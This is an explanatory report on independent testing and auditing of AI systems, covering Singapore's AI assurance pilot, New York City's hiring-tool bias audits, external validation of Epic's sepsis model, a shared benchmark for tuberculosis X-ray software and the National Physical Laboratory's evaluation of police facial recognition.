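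Testers simulated about 100 conversations for each topic that Changi Airport's chatbot covers. Guardrails AI's *Testing Changi Airport's Chatbot* (2025) explains that the team changed its priorities midway after noticing recurring patterns. This flexibility is an advantage over a fixed list of tests, but it makes results harder to compare between applications.

People who know what a right answer looks like were scarce in all these cases. Colonoscopy experts had to provide the reference answers, and wealth management experts had to decide whether an email was suitable as well as fluent, but these experts are busy with their ordinary jobs. The AI Verify Foundation concludes that human experts are critical at every stage of testing, and the case reports support this.

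### Who bore the costs

Both sides gave a good deal of staff time:

| Application | Deployer's or vendor's hours | Tester's hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital report summaries | About 30 for both sides together | Included in the 30 |
| FinMate | 30 | 120 |
| CheckMate | Not stated | 137 |
| Standard Chartered's emails | 100 | 520 |
| UOB's chatbot | 80 | 520 |

Computing cost very little compared with testers' time. Standard Chartered's case report says that running language models cost a few hundred dollars. FinMate's cost was about 290 Singapore dollars, kept down by free use of a model from the technology company HPE. At $150 an hour, 520 hours of a tester's time would come to $78,000.

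The hospital's test probably cost so much less partly because the hospital could supply real reports and expert answers, while PwC had to help create both the test cases and a way to mark them. The tests also differed in scope, so this does not explain the whole difference in cost. But a deployer that keeps a set of real cases with checked answers should be able to get more from an auditor for the same fee.

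These case reports record hours and computing costs but no fees, so it is unclear whether any deployer paid its tester. The testers had other reasons to take part. According to the AI Verify Foundation, the scheme that followed offers testers introductions to potential customers and a chance to try their methods on real applications, and offers deployers "limited funding to access specialist expertise". Most likely, each side in the pilot mainly paid for its own time, with testers treating theirs partly as marketing. If so, the hours are a better guide to what such a test would cost than what the participants actually spent.

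### From pilot to sandbox

On 7 July 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA turned the pilot into a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes an arrangement much like the pilot's, with up to three months of testing and a published case report at the end. Despite its name, the sandbox does not provide a software environment for testing, and completing it does not bring regulatory approval. The foundation says deployers choose their testers after "commercial discussions", so clients keep their usual power over the auditor.

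By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total appears to include the pilot, because the foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 17 cases from 2025 and 13 from 2026. So the permanent scheme produced fewer cases in its first ten months than the pilot did in about three. Stricter entry rules may be the reason, since an application must now teach the organisers something new. That requirement makes sense for research, but it could exclude a hospital that wants a test another hospital has already had.

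Changi General Hospital returned with a different application, a chatbot that gives junior doctors clinical guidance. Two other deployers from the pilot, Fourtitude and NCS, also returned, and all three used a different tester the second time. Their return is better evidence that they found the exercise useful than a press release quotation, though they may also have valued the publicity. The hiring software company impress.ai, which joined in 2026, openly gives a commercial reason for taking part. It says in *Savos featured in AI Verify Foundation's Global AI Assurance Case Studies* (2026) that large customers increasingly expect this kind of scrutiny.

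The pilot also led to written guidance. IMDA published a draft Starter Kit that covers four common risks: invented content, undesirable content, leaks of data, and prompts designed to make an application misbehave. Participants had asked for an accreditation scheme as well, and EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reports that one for testing firms was due to start by the third quarter of 2026. (EDB is Singapore's Economic Development Board.)

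### How far to trust the pilot

The pilot is good evidence that an outsider can test a working generative application within a few months, and of the obstacles to doing so. It is weak evidence that such testing improves applications, because the participants volunteered and there was no comparison group. The volunteers were probably more confident in their systems, or more interested in testing, than a typical hospital or bank. If FinMate improved during 2025, it might have done so without the testing, because its developers were still working on it and the models available to them were getting better.

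The organisers also had a stake in a good outcome. Their stated aims included laying the groundwork for a "viable assurance market" and informing the development of testing software, including the foundation's own. The case reports may still be accurate, and they include frank accounts of practical difficulties, but the deployers and testers supplied the material for them, and no participant had much reason to publish a bad score. Standard Chartered's report carries a notice that PwC prepared it with the bank and that nobody should rely on it for any purpose beyond the pilot. The bank's customers therefore cannot treat it as an assurance that the emails are accurate.

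The sandbox could produce stronger evidence with little extra work. The foundation could test a random half of the willing applicants immediately and the other half six months later. Just before the second round of testing, it could compare the two groups' error rates on new cases. It could publish the totals without naming anyone.

### Carnegie Mellon's framework

The Singapore testers measured what applications produced but were not asked whether anyone needed them. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University came at the problem from the other side. Their framework, in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, covers a system's whole life, starting with the decision to build it. They call it assurance rather than audit because they want it to be constructive and to happen repeatedly. The assessor works in four steps:

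1. Identify the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users, and those whom the system affects.
2. Interview them about each stage of the system's life, and collect its data, code, models and documents.
3. Use a table of good practice to rate both the process and the result at each stage as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading.
4. Give the whole system one of four grades and write a report with recommendations.

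The lowest grade means that the assessor did not have enough access to judge. This is useful because a client that withholds its records gets a visibly poor grade instead of a discreet note about the report's limits. The table weights all its subcategories equally, which is harder to defend. For a housing agency, whether the tool sends help to the right families surely matters more than how well it fits existing workflows.

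The researchers tried the framework on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents that a large private company had already abandoned. They interviewed four employees and learned that the company's leaders had pushed for the tool because they wanted to show they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. The developers had not properly consulted the intended users, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for".

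The other system helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, and the agency was still testing it. The researchers interviewed seven people there, including three users. One user wanted to know how the model affected the people it was meant to help, but had no way to get concrete information about this. Three successive teams had worked on the system, and knowledge had been lost in the process.

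These are serious faults, and accuracy tests would not have found them. But the trials tested only part of the framework. The researchers did not collect data, performance figures or documents from either system, so they could not try out the framework's ratings of results. An assessor without that material might have to give the lowest grade on the researchers' own scale. They also interviewed nobody who needed housing, and one user doubted that such people would understand the questions. Everyone already knew that the document tool had failed, which makes the causes much easier to spot.

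The researchers then gave a ten-minute presentation of the framework to each of six experts, whom they found through their own contacts and referrals. Five came from large financial or car companies and one from a non-profit. Most thought the framework comprehensive and easy to learn. Three worried that assessors might make errors, for instance because their judgments differed, and one said several times that the framework was too general. The criticisms are more informative than the approval, which followed only a short presentation, because they came from people who do this work. The research centre that helped to fund the study is sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance.

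One expert, a lawyer at a car company, could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, since internal teams know the business and the system better. Three of the six experts thought that versions for particular sectors would make companies more willing. The researchers suggest starting early, when faults are cheaper to fix and the people who made the decisions are still around. An early check could take fairly little staff time, as each of their 11 interviews at the two organisations took one or two hours. But it would have no outputs to measure, so an application that passed would still need, before launch, the kind of testing done in Singapore.

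## The published record of New York's hiring audits

The organisations in Singapore's pilot volunteered, but since July 2023 New York City has required employers that use certain hiring software to commission outside audits and publish a summary, whether or not they expect good results. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Few employers have published an audit, and the published audits often reveal little about how the software treats the employer's own applicants.

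### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. They must post a summary of the results on their website before using the tool. They must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. They can be fined up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

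The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which also enforces the law, defined the tools it covers narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An employer needs an audit only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer that gives a software score 40% of the weight and two human ratings 30% each must commission an audit, but one that weights all three equally does not have to.

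New York's safeguards for auditor independence are weaker than the ones that failed in Gujarat. An auditor does not count as independent if it helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial stake in either. But the employer can still choose and pay the auditor, an arrangement at grade 2 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a vendor may commission the audit instead, and the city does not approve auditors.

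### The impact ratio and the missing pass mark

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. The auditor repeats the calculation for each race and each combination of race and sex.

New York's law borrows the calculation behind the four-fifths rule but not its threshold of 0.8. That threshold is only a rule of thumb, and a ratio on either side of it does not settle whether there was illegal discrimination. Under this law, an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. In one of the department's own examples of a completed audit, a tool that scores applicants on "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. Many of New York's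 bias audits are not really audits by ISO's definition, because they report ratios without evaluating them against any criteria.

When a tool scores applicants without selecting any, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. About half of applicants pass this cut-off, so the result can miss a larger gap among the top scorers. If each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, a ratio of 0.85 between two groups' shares above the median falls to about two thirds for an employer that interviews only the top 5% of applicants.

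### Applicants whose sex or race is unknown

Many applicants do not state their sex or race. The city does not allow auditors to infer the missing information, so they have to leave these applicants out of the calculation and report how many there were. If many are left out, the published ratio may be far from the true one.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, worked out how far. If the tool selected s of the n applicants known to be women, and the sex of x more is unknown, the women's true selection rate must lie between two limits:

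lowest rate = s / (n + x)

highest rate = (s + x) / (n + x)

The lowest rate assumes that everyone in the unknown group is a woman whom the tool rejected, and the highest that everyone is a woman whom it selected. Add 50 applicants of unknown sex to the earlier example, and the women's rate could be anywhere from 40/150 to 90/150. With the men's rate held at 50%, the ratio could lie between 0.53 and 1.2. (At 1.2, women would be the most selected group, and the ratio to report would be the men's, 0.83.)

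The range narrows if the auditor knows or assumes more about the missing applicants:

| About the 50 applicants of unknown sex | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 27% to 60% | 0.53 to 1.20 |
| Half are women, as among the other applicants | 32% to 52% | 0.64 to 1.04 |
| The tool selected 20 of them | 31% to 50% | 0.62 to 1.00 |

The last row needs no assumption about who the missing applicants are, because the employer knows how many of them the tool selected. The city doesn't require employers to publish that number, but Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws do so. Publishing it would cost employers almost nothing.

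They also applied their limits to the real audits that gave a count of missing applicants. On the extreme assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8, compared with 28% if the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others. These percentages measure the uncertainty in the audits and don't estimate how many tools break the four-fifths rule.

### What the published audits contain

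The city keeps no public register of audits, so Gerchick and her five co-authors spent hundreds of hours searching employers', vendors' and auditors' websites. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports by 11 auditors. The reports covered 116 audits, counting each combination of tool and job separately. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which wants stricter rules on hiring algorithms, but the team published its data and code so others can check the counts.

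In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Some ratios will be low by chance because each audit contains many, so this is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. Combining seven racial groups with two sexes gives 14 groups. If each group had 100 applicants and the tool gave every applicant a 50% chance of selection, the lowest group's selection rate would typically be about 70% of the highest group's by chance alone. Larger groups would reduce this effect, but many real groups are small.

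All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparing men with women alone. Gerchick and colleagues also counted each breakdown within an audit as a separate set of results. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-White group did less than four-fifths as well as a White one, while the rest showed no clear trend. Some of the low ratios probably reflect real bias and others chance, but it is hard to tell which from the audits.

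The audits also calculated ratios inconsistently. Dividing by the highest rate should never give a ratio above 1, yet 54% of the audits had one. Auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison, partly because the rule lets them leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This exception keeps some meaningless numbers out of the published results, but it often leaves out Native American and Pacific Islander applicants as well.

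Basic information was often missing as well:

| What was missing | Share of audits |
|---|---|
| Date the employer began using the tool, which the law requires | 86% |
| Race or sex of some applicants | 83% |
| Job for which the employer used the tool | 62% |
| Name of the auditor | 3.4% |

If the reports don't identify the tool's version or the job, a reader cannot tell whether the ratio improved in the second year because the vendor improved the software or because the auditor used different applicants. Some employers erased the earlier results by posting the new report at the same address.

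### Whose applicants the auditor counted

An employer can rely on an audit that pools applicants from many companies, provided the employer contributed its own records or had never used the tool before. The companies need not have been hiring for the same kind of job. Pooling gives the auditor more applicants, which helps with small groups, but it can also hide a problem at one employer.

Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women at one company, a ratio of 0.5. The company's records are pooled with those of other employers, at which the tool selected 2,000 of 5,000 men and 2,000 of 5,000 women. The pooled ratio is 0.99. The company can lawfully post that figure on its website, and a woman thinking of applying there would see no sign of the disparity. A Stanford study found that hiring tools can indeed pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role, according to Dunham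 (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*.

Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in its audit. They found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted reports by the auditor DCI Consulting Group on HireVue tools, and that many of the numbers in them were identical. The most likely explanation is that the reports drew on the same analyses. The rule may well allow this, but anyone who treated each report as separate evidence about the software would be counting the same applicants more than once.

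Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used "test data", which the city permits when there are too few real records. The researchers could not identify the source for the remaining 9%. The city set no standards for test data because it wanted to let good practice develop. Some auditors used that freedom to generate applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so with enough invented applicants the ratios will be close to 1 however biased the real tool is.

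Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A good auditor can use this freedom to investigate further. But the required minimum is only a set of division calculations, and Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* how the audit firm Eticas built software to automate them. An employer that wants only to comply has little reason to pay for more.

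Some auditors nevertheless drew strong conclusions. One declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### Employers that published nothing

Wright and colleagues examined the law from a job seeker's point of view. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report.

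The sample leans towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, so we can learn little from it about shops and warehouses. Students also missed some reports, though an audit that a trained student cannot find in half an hour is of little use to an applicant. The students often ran out of time after clicking through 17 or more pages, and many of the documents they mistook for audits were privacy notices or diversity statements.

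Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but they cannot tell whether the other 95% are breaking the law, because only the employer knows how much weight it gives the software. The researchers call this "null compliance". An employer without a published report may use no automated tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have commissioned an audit and kept it private.

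Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. One employer had posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its software was not covered.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these early reports, about 2%, were below 0.8. The later finding that 53% of audits had a low ratio is higher mostly because it counts audits rather than individual ratios. An audit that covers two sexes, seven races and 14 combinations has 23 ratios. If 2% of ratios were low and were distributed at random, roughly 40% of such audits would contain at least one low ratio.

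### What auditors said about unpublished results

In a companion study from 2024, Groves and different co-authors interviewed people who carry out these audits. According to Wright and colleagues, the auditors said that many, if not most, hiring tools on the market break the four-fifths rule. Several also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit.

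The auditors' estimate is an impression, and their clients may not be typical of employers. But auditors see unpublished results, and their account fits employers' incentives. An employer that posts a low ratio gives evidence to a rejected applicant's lawyer. If it posts nothing, it risks a fine only if the city notices, and Wright and colleagues calculate that the fine would be at most $547,500 a year. One employer took down a report with two low ratios before the students began their search. It did not respond to the researchers, so its reason is unknown.

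Gerchick and colleagues report that the auditors also struggled to get the data they needed and worried that the law's loose wording would let bad actors pick whichever figures looked best. Making the audit compulsory did not solve the problem of access, because the law requires the employer to get the audit, and the employer usually leases the software. Much of what an auditor needs belongs to the vendor, which has no duty under the law.

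### How the city enforced the law

The department relied mainly on complaints and received few. In June 2025 its commissioner told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to build that expertise. *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) describes the department's policy as an "education-first approach".

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that state auditors tested the city's complaint line and found that 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one test caller was told to take the complaint to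 the employer. A lack of complaints is therefore very weak evidence that employers were complying.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and public posting. These violations were not proven, and a single company could account for several. But the state's count is more credible because the department had not used its own investigation workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

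The department had taken its 32 companies from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had published, so all of them had posted something. An employer that ignored the law completely was therefore less likely to attract attention than one that had tried to follow it.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to fix the complaint system, check that employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to look for violations before receiving complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the state had found. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though it had done little to look for any. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells these audits and benefits when employers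 expect a crackdown, but their account of the department's refusals goes against that interest because it makes a crackdown seem less likely.

### Enforcement in 2026

Samuel Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in January 2026 under a new mayor. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that he has more money, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list any automated hiring tools they use. In the autumn, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

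There is little public sign yet that the city's aggressive enforcement has reached the hiring law. According to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership*, the first priorities of the new leadership at the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection were hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. Its best-known action for job seekers concerned employment agencies that charge illegal advance fees. The department won an order for more than $2.2 million in penalties against one of them, about four times the most that an employer could owe in a year for using one unaudited hiring tool. *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

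### A narrow definition or weak enforcement

The two main possible explanations for the low number of audits are that the definition excludes most employers, or that employers that should comply do not because nobody checks.

The definition probably accounts for much of the gap. Nearly all the employers that replied to Wright and colleagues said it excluded them, and many could be right. Over 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but some of that software only stores and sorts applications, and few companies let a score outweigh every other factor. An employer can also easily avoid an audit by describing a tool's score as equal to a recruiter's opinion, even if another company would need an audit to use the same tool on the same applicants.

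Weak enforcement better explains the behaviour of employers that accept that the law covers them. A company that has paid for an audit can easily find out when it began using the tool, yet 86% of audits omitted the date. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other companies may have stopped using their tools, and the researchers may have missed a few reports, but others probably let the yearly audit lapse. The clients who paid for audits but kept them private had not concluded that the law excluded them either.

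The two explanations also reinforce each other. Applicants cannot see how much weight an employer gives a score, so a system based on complaints will almost never catch an employer that applies the definition dishonestly. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that the department could act on its own initiative and rarely did. If the Comptroller is right, the department could settle much of the question by picking 100 large employers at random, asking each which tools it uses and how it weighs their scores, and checking a few of the answers against hiring records. If nearly all turned out to be exempt, the council would need to widen the definition, but if many were not, the city would need to fine some of them.

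### Lessons for other mandates

New York's record cannot show whether the law reduced discrimination, because there are no comparable figures from before July 2023 and the published audits cover an unknown share of the tools in use, probably those with better results. It also provides little evidence about laws that work differently. Some medical devices cannot lawfully be sold in the EU without a notified body's certificate, whereas a New York employer can start using a hiring tool without showing the city anything.

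The record is more useful to legislators who plan to let organisations decide for themselves whether a law covers them. The EU's AI Act also lets providers decide, but one that considers its listed system exempt must document its reasons and register the system, so regulators will at least know which systems to check. New York could require the same of employers. Gerchick and colleagues go further, proposing that employers file each audit in a standard format, with the enforcing agency and in a permanent public archive, before they use the tool. This would solve the problems of overwritten reports and hours of searching, but it would not make a random-number audit more informative.

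Publication is harder to get right because, as Wright and colleagues note, no federal agency protects an employer that publishes a bad result to comply with a city law. The most honest employers therefore take on the greatest legal risk. Legislators could offer limited protection to an employer that publishes a low ratio and fixes the tool by a deadline. This would probably lead to more bad results being published, but it would weaken the claims of applicants the tool had already rejected, whom the law was meant to help.

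## Independent measurements of systems already in use

New York's employers hold the data on their hiring tools and largely decide what the public sees. Outsiders can measure some other systems more easily, without waiting for the vendor to commission the work. A hospital's doctors can compare a model's scores with what happened to their patients, much as researchers did when they exposed the algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for medical need. A laboratory can photograph volunteers, run the pictures through face recognition software and check every result, because it knows who is in each picture.

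### External and local validation

External validation measures a model's performance on data from outside the setting in which its developers built it. Local validation measures performance on the deployer's own cases, before and during use. A hospital buying a model needs external validation to judge whether the vendor's reported performance holds in other settings, and local validation to learn whether the model works on its own wards. If the hospital had no part in developing the model, one study on its own patients can do both.

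To test a model that predicts an illness, researchers include every patient from a given period, so that nobody can pick the easy cases. They define the illness without using the model's scores, discard any score produced after the illness began, and compare the remaining scores with which patients became ill.

Awais and Rehman (2026) argue in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* that the accuracy of software that reads medical scans depends on the hospital as well as the algorithm. Scanners differ, technicians use them differently, and a disease may be common in one city and rare in another. As a minimum that a department without data scientists could manage, they suggest collecting a representative set of local scans, comparing the software's output with radiologists' readings or a better reference, and checking each major scanner separately.

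### The Epic sepsis model in 2021

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better when treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies health records software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) describes a test of Epic's model by University of Michigan researchers on 27,697 of the university's patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of these patients' 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Michigan was Epic's customer, so ISO would class this as a second-party check, but Epic did not choose the research question.

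The main result was an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, so guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

The AUC covers every possible alert threshold at once, but a hospital has to choose one. At a score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the results were as follows:

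| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Model raised no alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

The model's sensitivity, the share of patients with sepsis whom it flagged, was 33%, so it missed two thirds of the cases. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were correct, was 12%, which means that staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had given timely antibiotics, without the model's help, to all but 183 of the 843 patients with sepsis whom it flagged. The model therefore found one patient with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics for every 38 patients it flagged.

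In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich reports Epic's reply that the researchers had used a low threshold suited to a rapid response team, had skipped the tuning a hospital should do first, and had shown that the model could find 183 patients whom doctors might have missed. The last point is fair, and a hospital with enough staff might accept 38 checks for each such patient. The complaint about the threshold is weaker, because a higher one would have reduced false alarms but missed more than the two thirds of cases the model already missed, and changing the threshold does not affect the AUC.

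Much of the gap between the two AUCs came from how each side defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes to decide who had it, and timed its onset from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one. A model can score well on Epic's definition by using signs that a doctor is already worried. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study whose researchers suspected that Epic's model was doing this.

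The result did not hold everywhere. A study of nine hospitals found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A randomised trial in the emergency department at MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital system, measured outcomes that patients care about, which an AUC does not. Patients got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see the tool's warnings. The warnings went to pharmacists as well as doctors, which may have mattered as much as the model's accuracy.

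### What Epic changed, and what later tests found

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that development had begun in February 2021, before the Michigan study was published, so the study cannot have been the only reason for the new version. The new model combines many small decision trees and uses an international consensus definition of sepsis. Hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients.

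The largest test so far is by Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They ran both versions on the same 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, and the new version did better at every site. Two other teams ran the new version silently, without showing its scores to clinicians:

| Test | Version | Hospital visits | AUC |
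|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | 1 | 38,455 | 0.63 |
| Four health systems, 2026 | 1 | 227,091 | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| Four health systems, 2026 | 2, tuned locally | 227,091 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Mass General Brigham, 2026 | 2, tuned locally | 198,494 | 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis |
| Tufts, 2026 | 2, not tuned | 31,951 | 0.86 per hospital stay, 0.62 per prediction |

Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. This required a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's threshold. The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis during that time, so the 60% overstates the share caught. At Michigan these patients were 30% of all sepsis cases, and including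 them lowers the share to about 42%.

False alarms remain common. Between 13% and 26% of patients flagged at the four systems had sepsis, roughly double the old version's rate. Clinicians there were already seeing the new alerts, which might have prompted them to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis. That would make the model appear more accurate than it is, although the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the switch.

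The silent tests avoid this problem. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the model at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, before deciding whether to use it. They counted 5,832 cases of sepsis under the research definition, 3,881 under one designed for public health surveillance and 2,366 under one based on Medicare's quality rules. For the same model and patients, the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition. A vendor could therefore pick the definition that gave the highest AUC. When the researchers kept only scores from before a doctor ordered a lactic acid test, a common sign of suspected sepsis, the AUC under the research definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

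The way researchers count predictions matters even more. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) first uses the common method, which takes one score per stay: the highest in the eight hours before sepsis, or the highest of the whole stay if the patient never had it. Patients without sepsis typically left within five hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them. When the researchers instead judged the model's predictions hour by hour, the AUC dropped from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from six to about 24. Hour-by-hour results at the other hospitals were better, perhaps because those hospitals had tuned the model.

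Wong and colleagues recommend muting repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. But at Tufts, muting alerts for eight hours after each one cut the AUC to 0.53, barely better than guessing, because an early false alarm could silence a later true one. A hospital should therefore test its muting rule along with the model.

### A shared test for tuberculosis software

Few hospitals could repeat all this work for every product on sale, but buyers of software that checks chest X-rays for tuberculosis can share much of it. The software gives each X-ray a score, and people whose X-rays score above a threshold go on to a laboratory test. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends such software for screening people aged 15 and over in certain groups, though it rates the certainty of the supporting evidence as low to moderate.

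*Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for comparing AI products that look for tuberculosis in X-rays. It is run by FIND, a non-profit that works on diagnostic tests. The platform uses anonymised X-rays, mostly from low- and middle-income countries, each linked to clinical records, laboratory results and expert readings. FIND tests every product on the same images against the same reference answers, and can break down the results by group. A fair comparison also depends on withholding the images from vendors, who could otherwise train their products to do well on them.

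A health ministry can use the results before it buys. Suppose it plans to screen 10,000 people, of whom 100 have tuberculosis, and that two products can each be set to catch 90 of them. If one wrongly flags 30% of healthy people and the other 40%, the ministry would send 990 more people for laboratory tests with the second. It could easily miss this difference if it relied on the vendors' brochures, since each vendor would have chosen its own patients and threshold.

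WHO still advises a short local study of people who come for routine screening, to confirm that the chosen threshold catches enough cases and to count the laboratory tests that follow. People who have had tuberculosis before tend to get more false alarms, and the disease can look unusual in older people and those with HIV. If the better product wrongly flagged 45% of healthy people in a region where many had recovered from the disease, the ministry would need 1,485 more tests than it had planned. Nguyen and colleagues also call for a new check after any substantial software update.

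This is a good approach for purchasing because the vendor does not choose the test and one evaluation serves many buyers. It suits X-rays particularly well, since competing products can all read the same image. Sepsis models are harder to compare this way because they work from live records, which each hospital keeps differently.

### Facial recognition in British policing

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database for a match to a face from, say, a security camera, and they run around 25,000 searches a month. In late 2023 the Home Office (the UK's interior ministry) and the police's chief scientific adviser commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the country's national measurement institute, to test the software, which is made by Cognitec.

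The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) explains how the laboratory tested the software. It searched for 401 volunteers, mostly actors, extras and police cadets, among about 180,000 real custody photographs, balanced by sex and ethnic group. In 3,513 searches the volunteer's photograph was in the database, and in 3,914 it was not. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches.

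With no threshold, however, the software also returns candidates when the person is not there. Police can avoid this by setting a minimum similarity score, at the cost of missing some true matches:

| Minimum score | Right person found | False candidate returned, all searches | Searches for Black women | Searches for Black men | Searches for White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
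| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 8.4% |

The people at risk from a false match are those whose photographs are in the database, because police may investigate them. Most people who are falsely matched belong to the same group as the person in the search photograph, so Black women in the database would face the most risk if police searched for every group equally often. But police search for some groups more often than others, and the laboratory calculated that this can affect who appears in the results more than the software's bias does.

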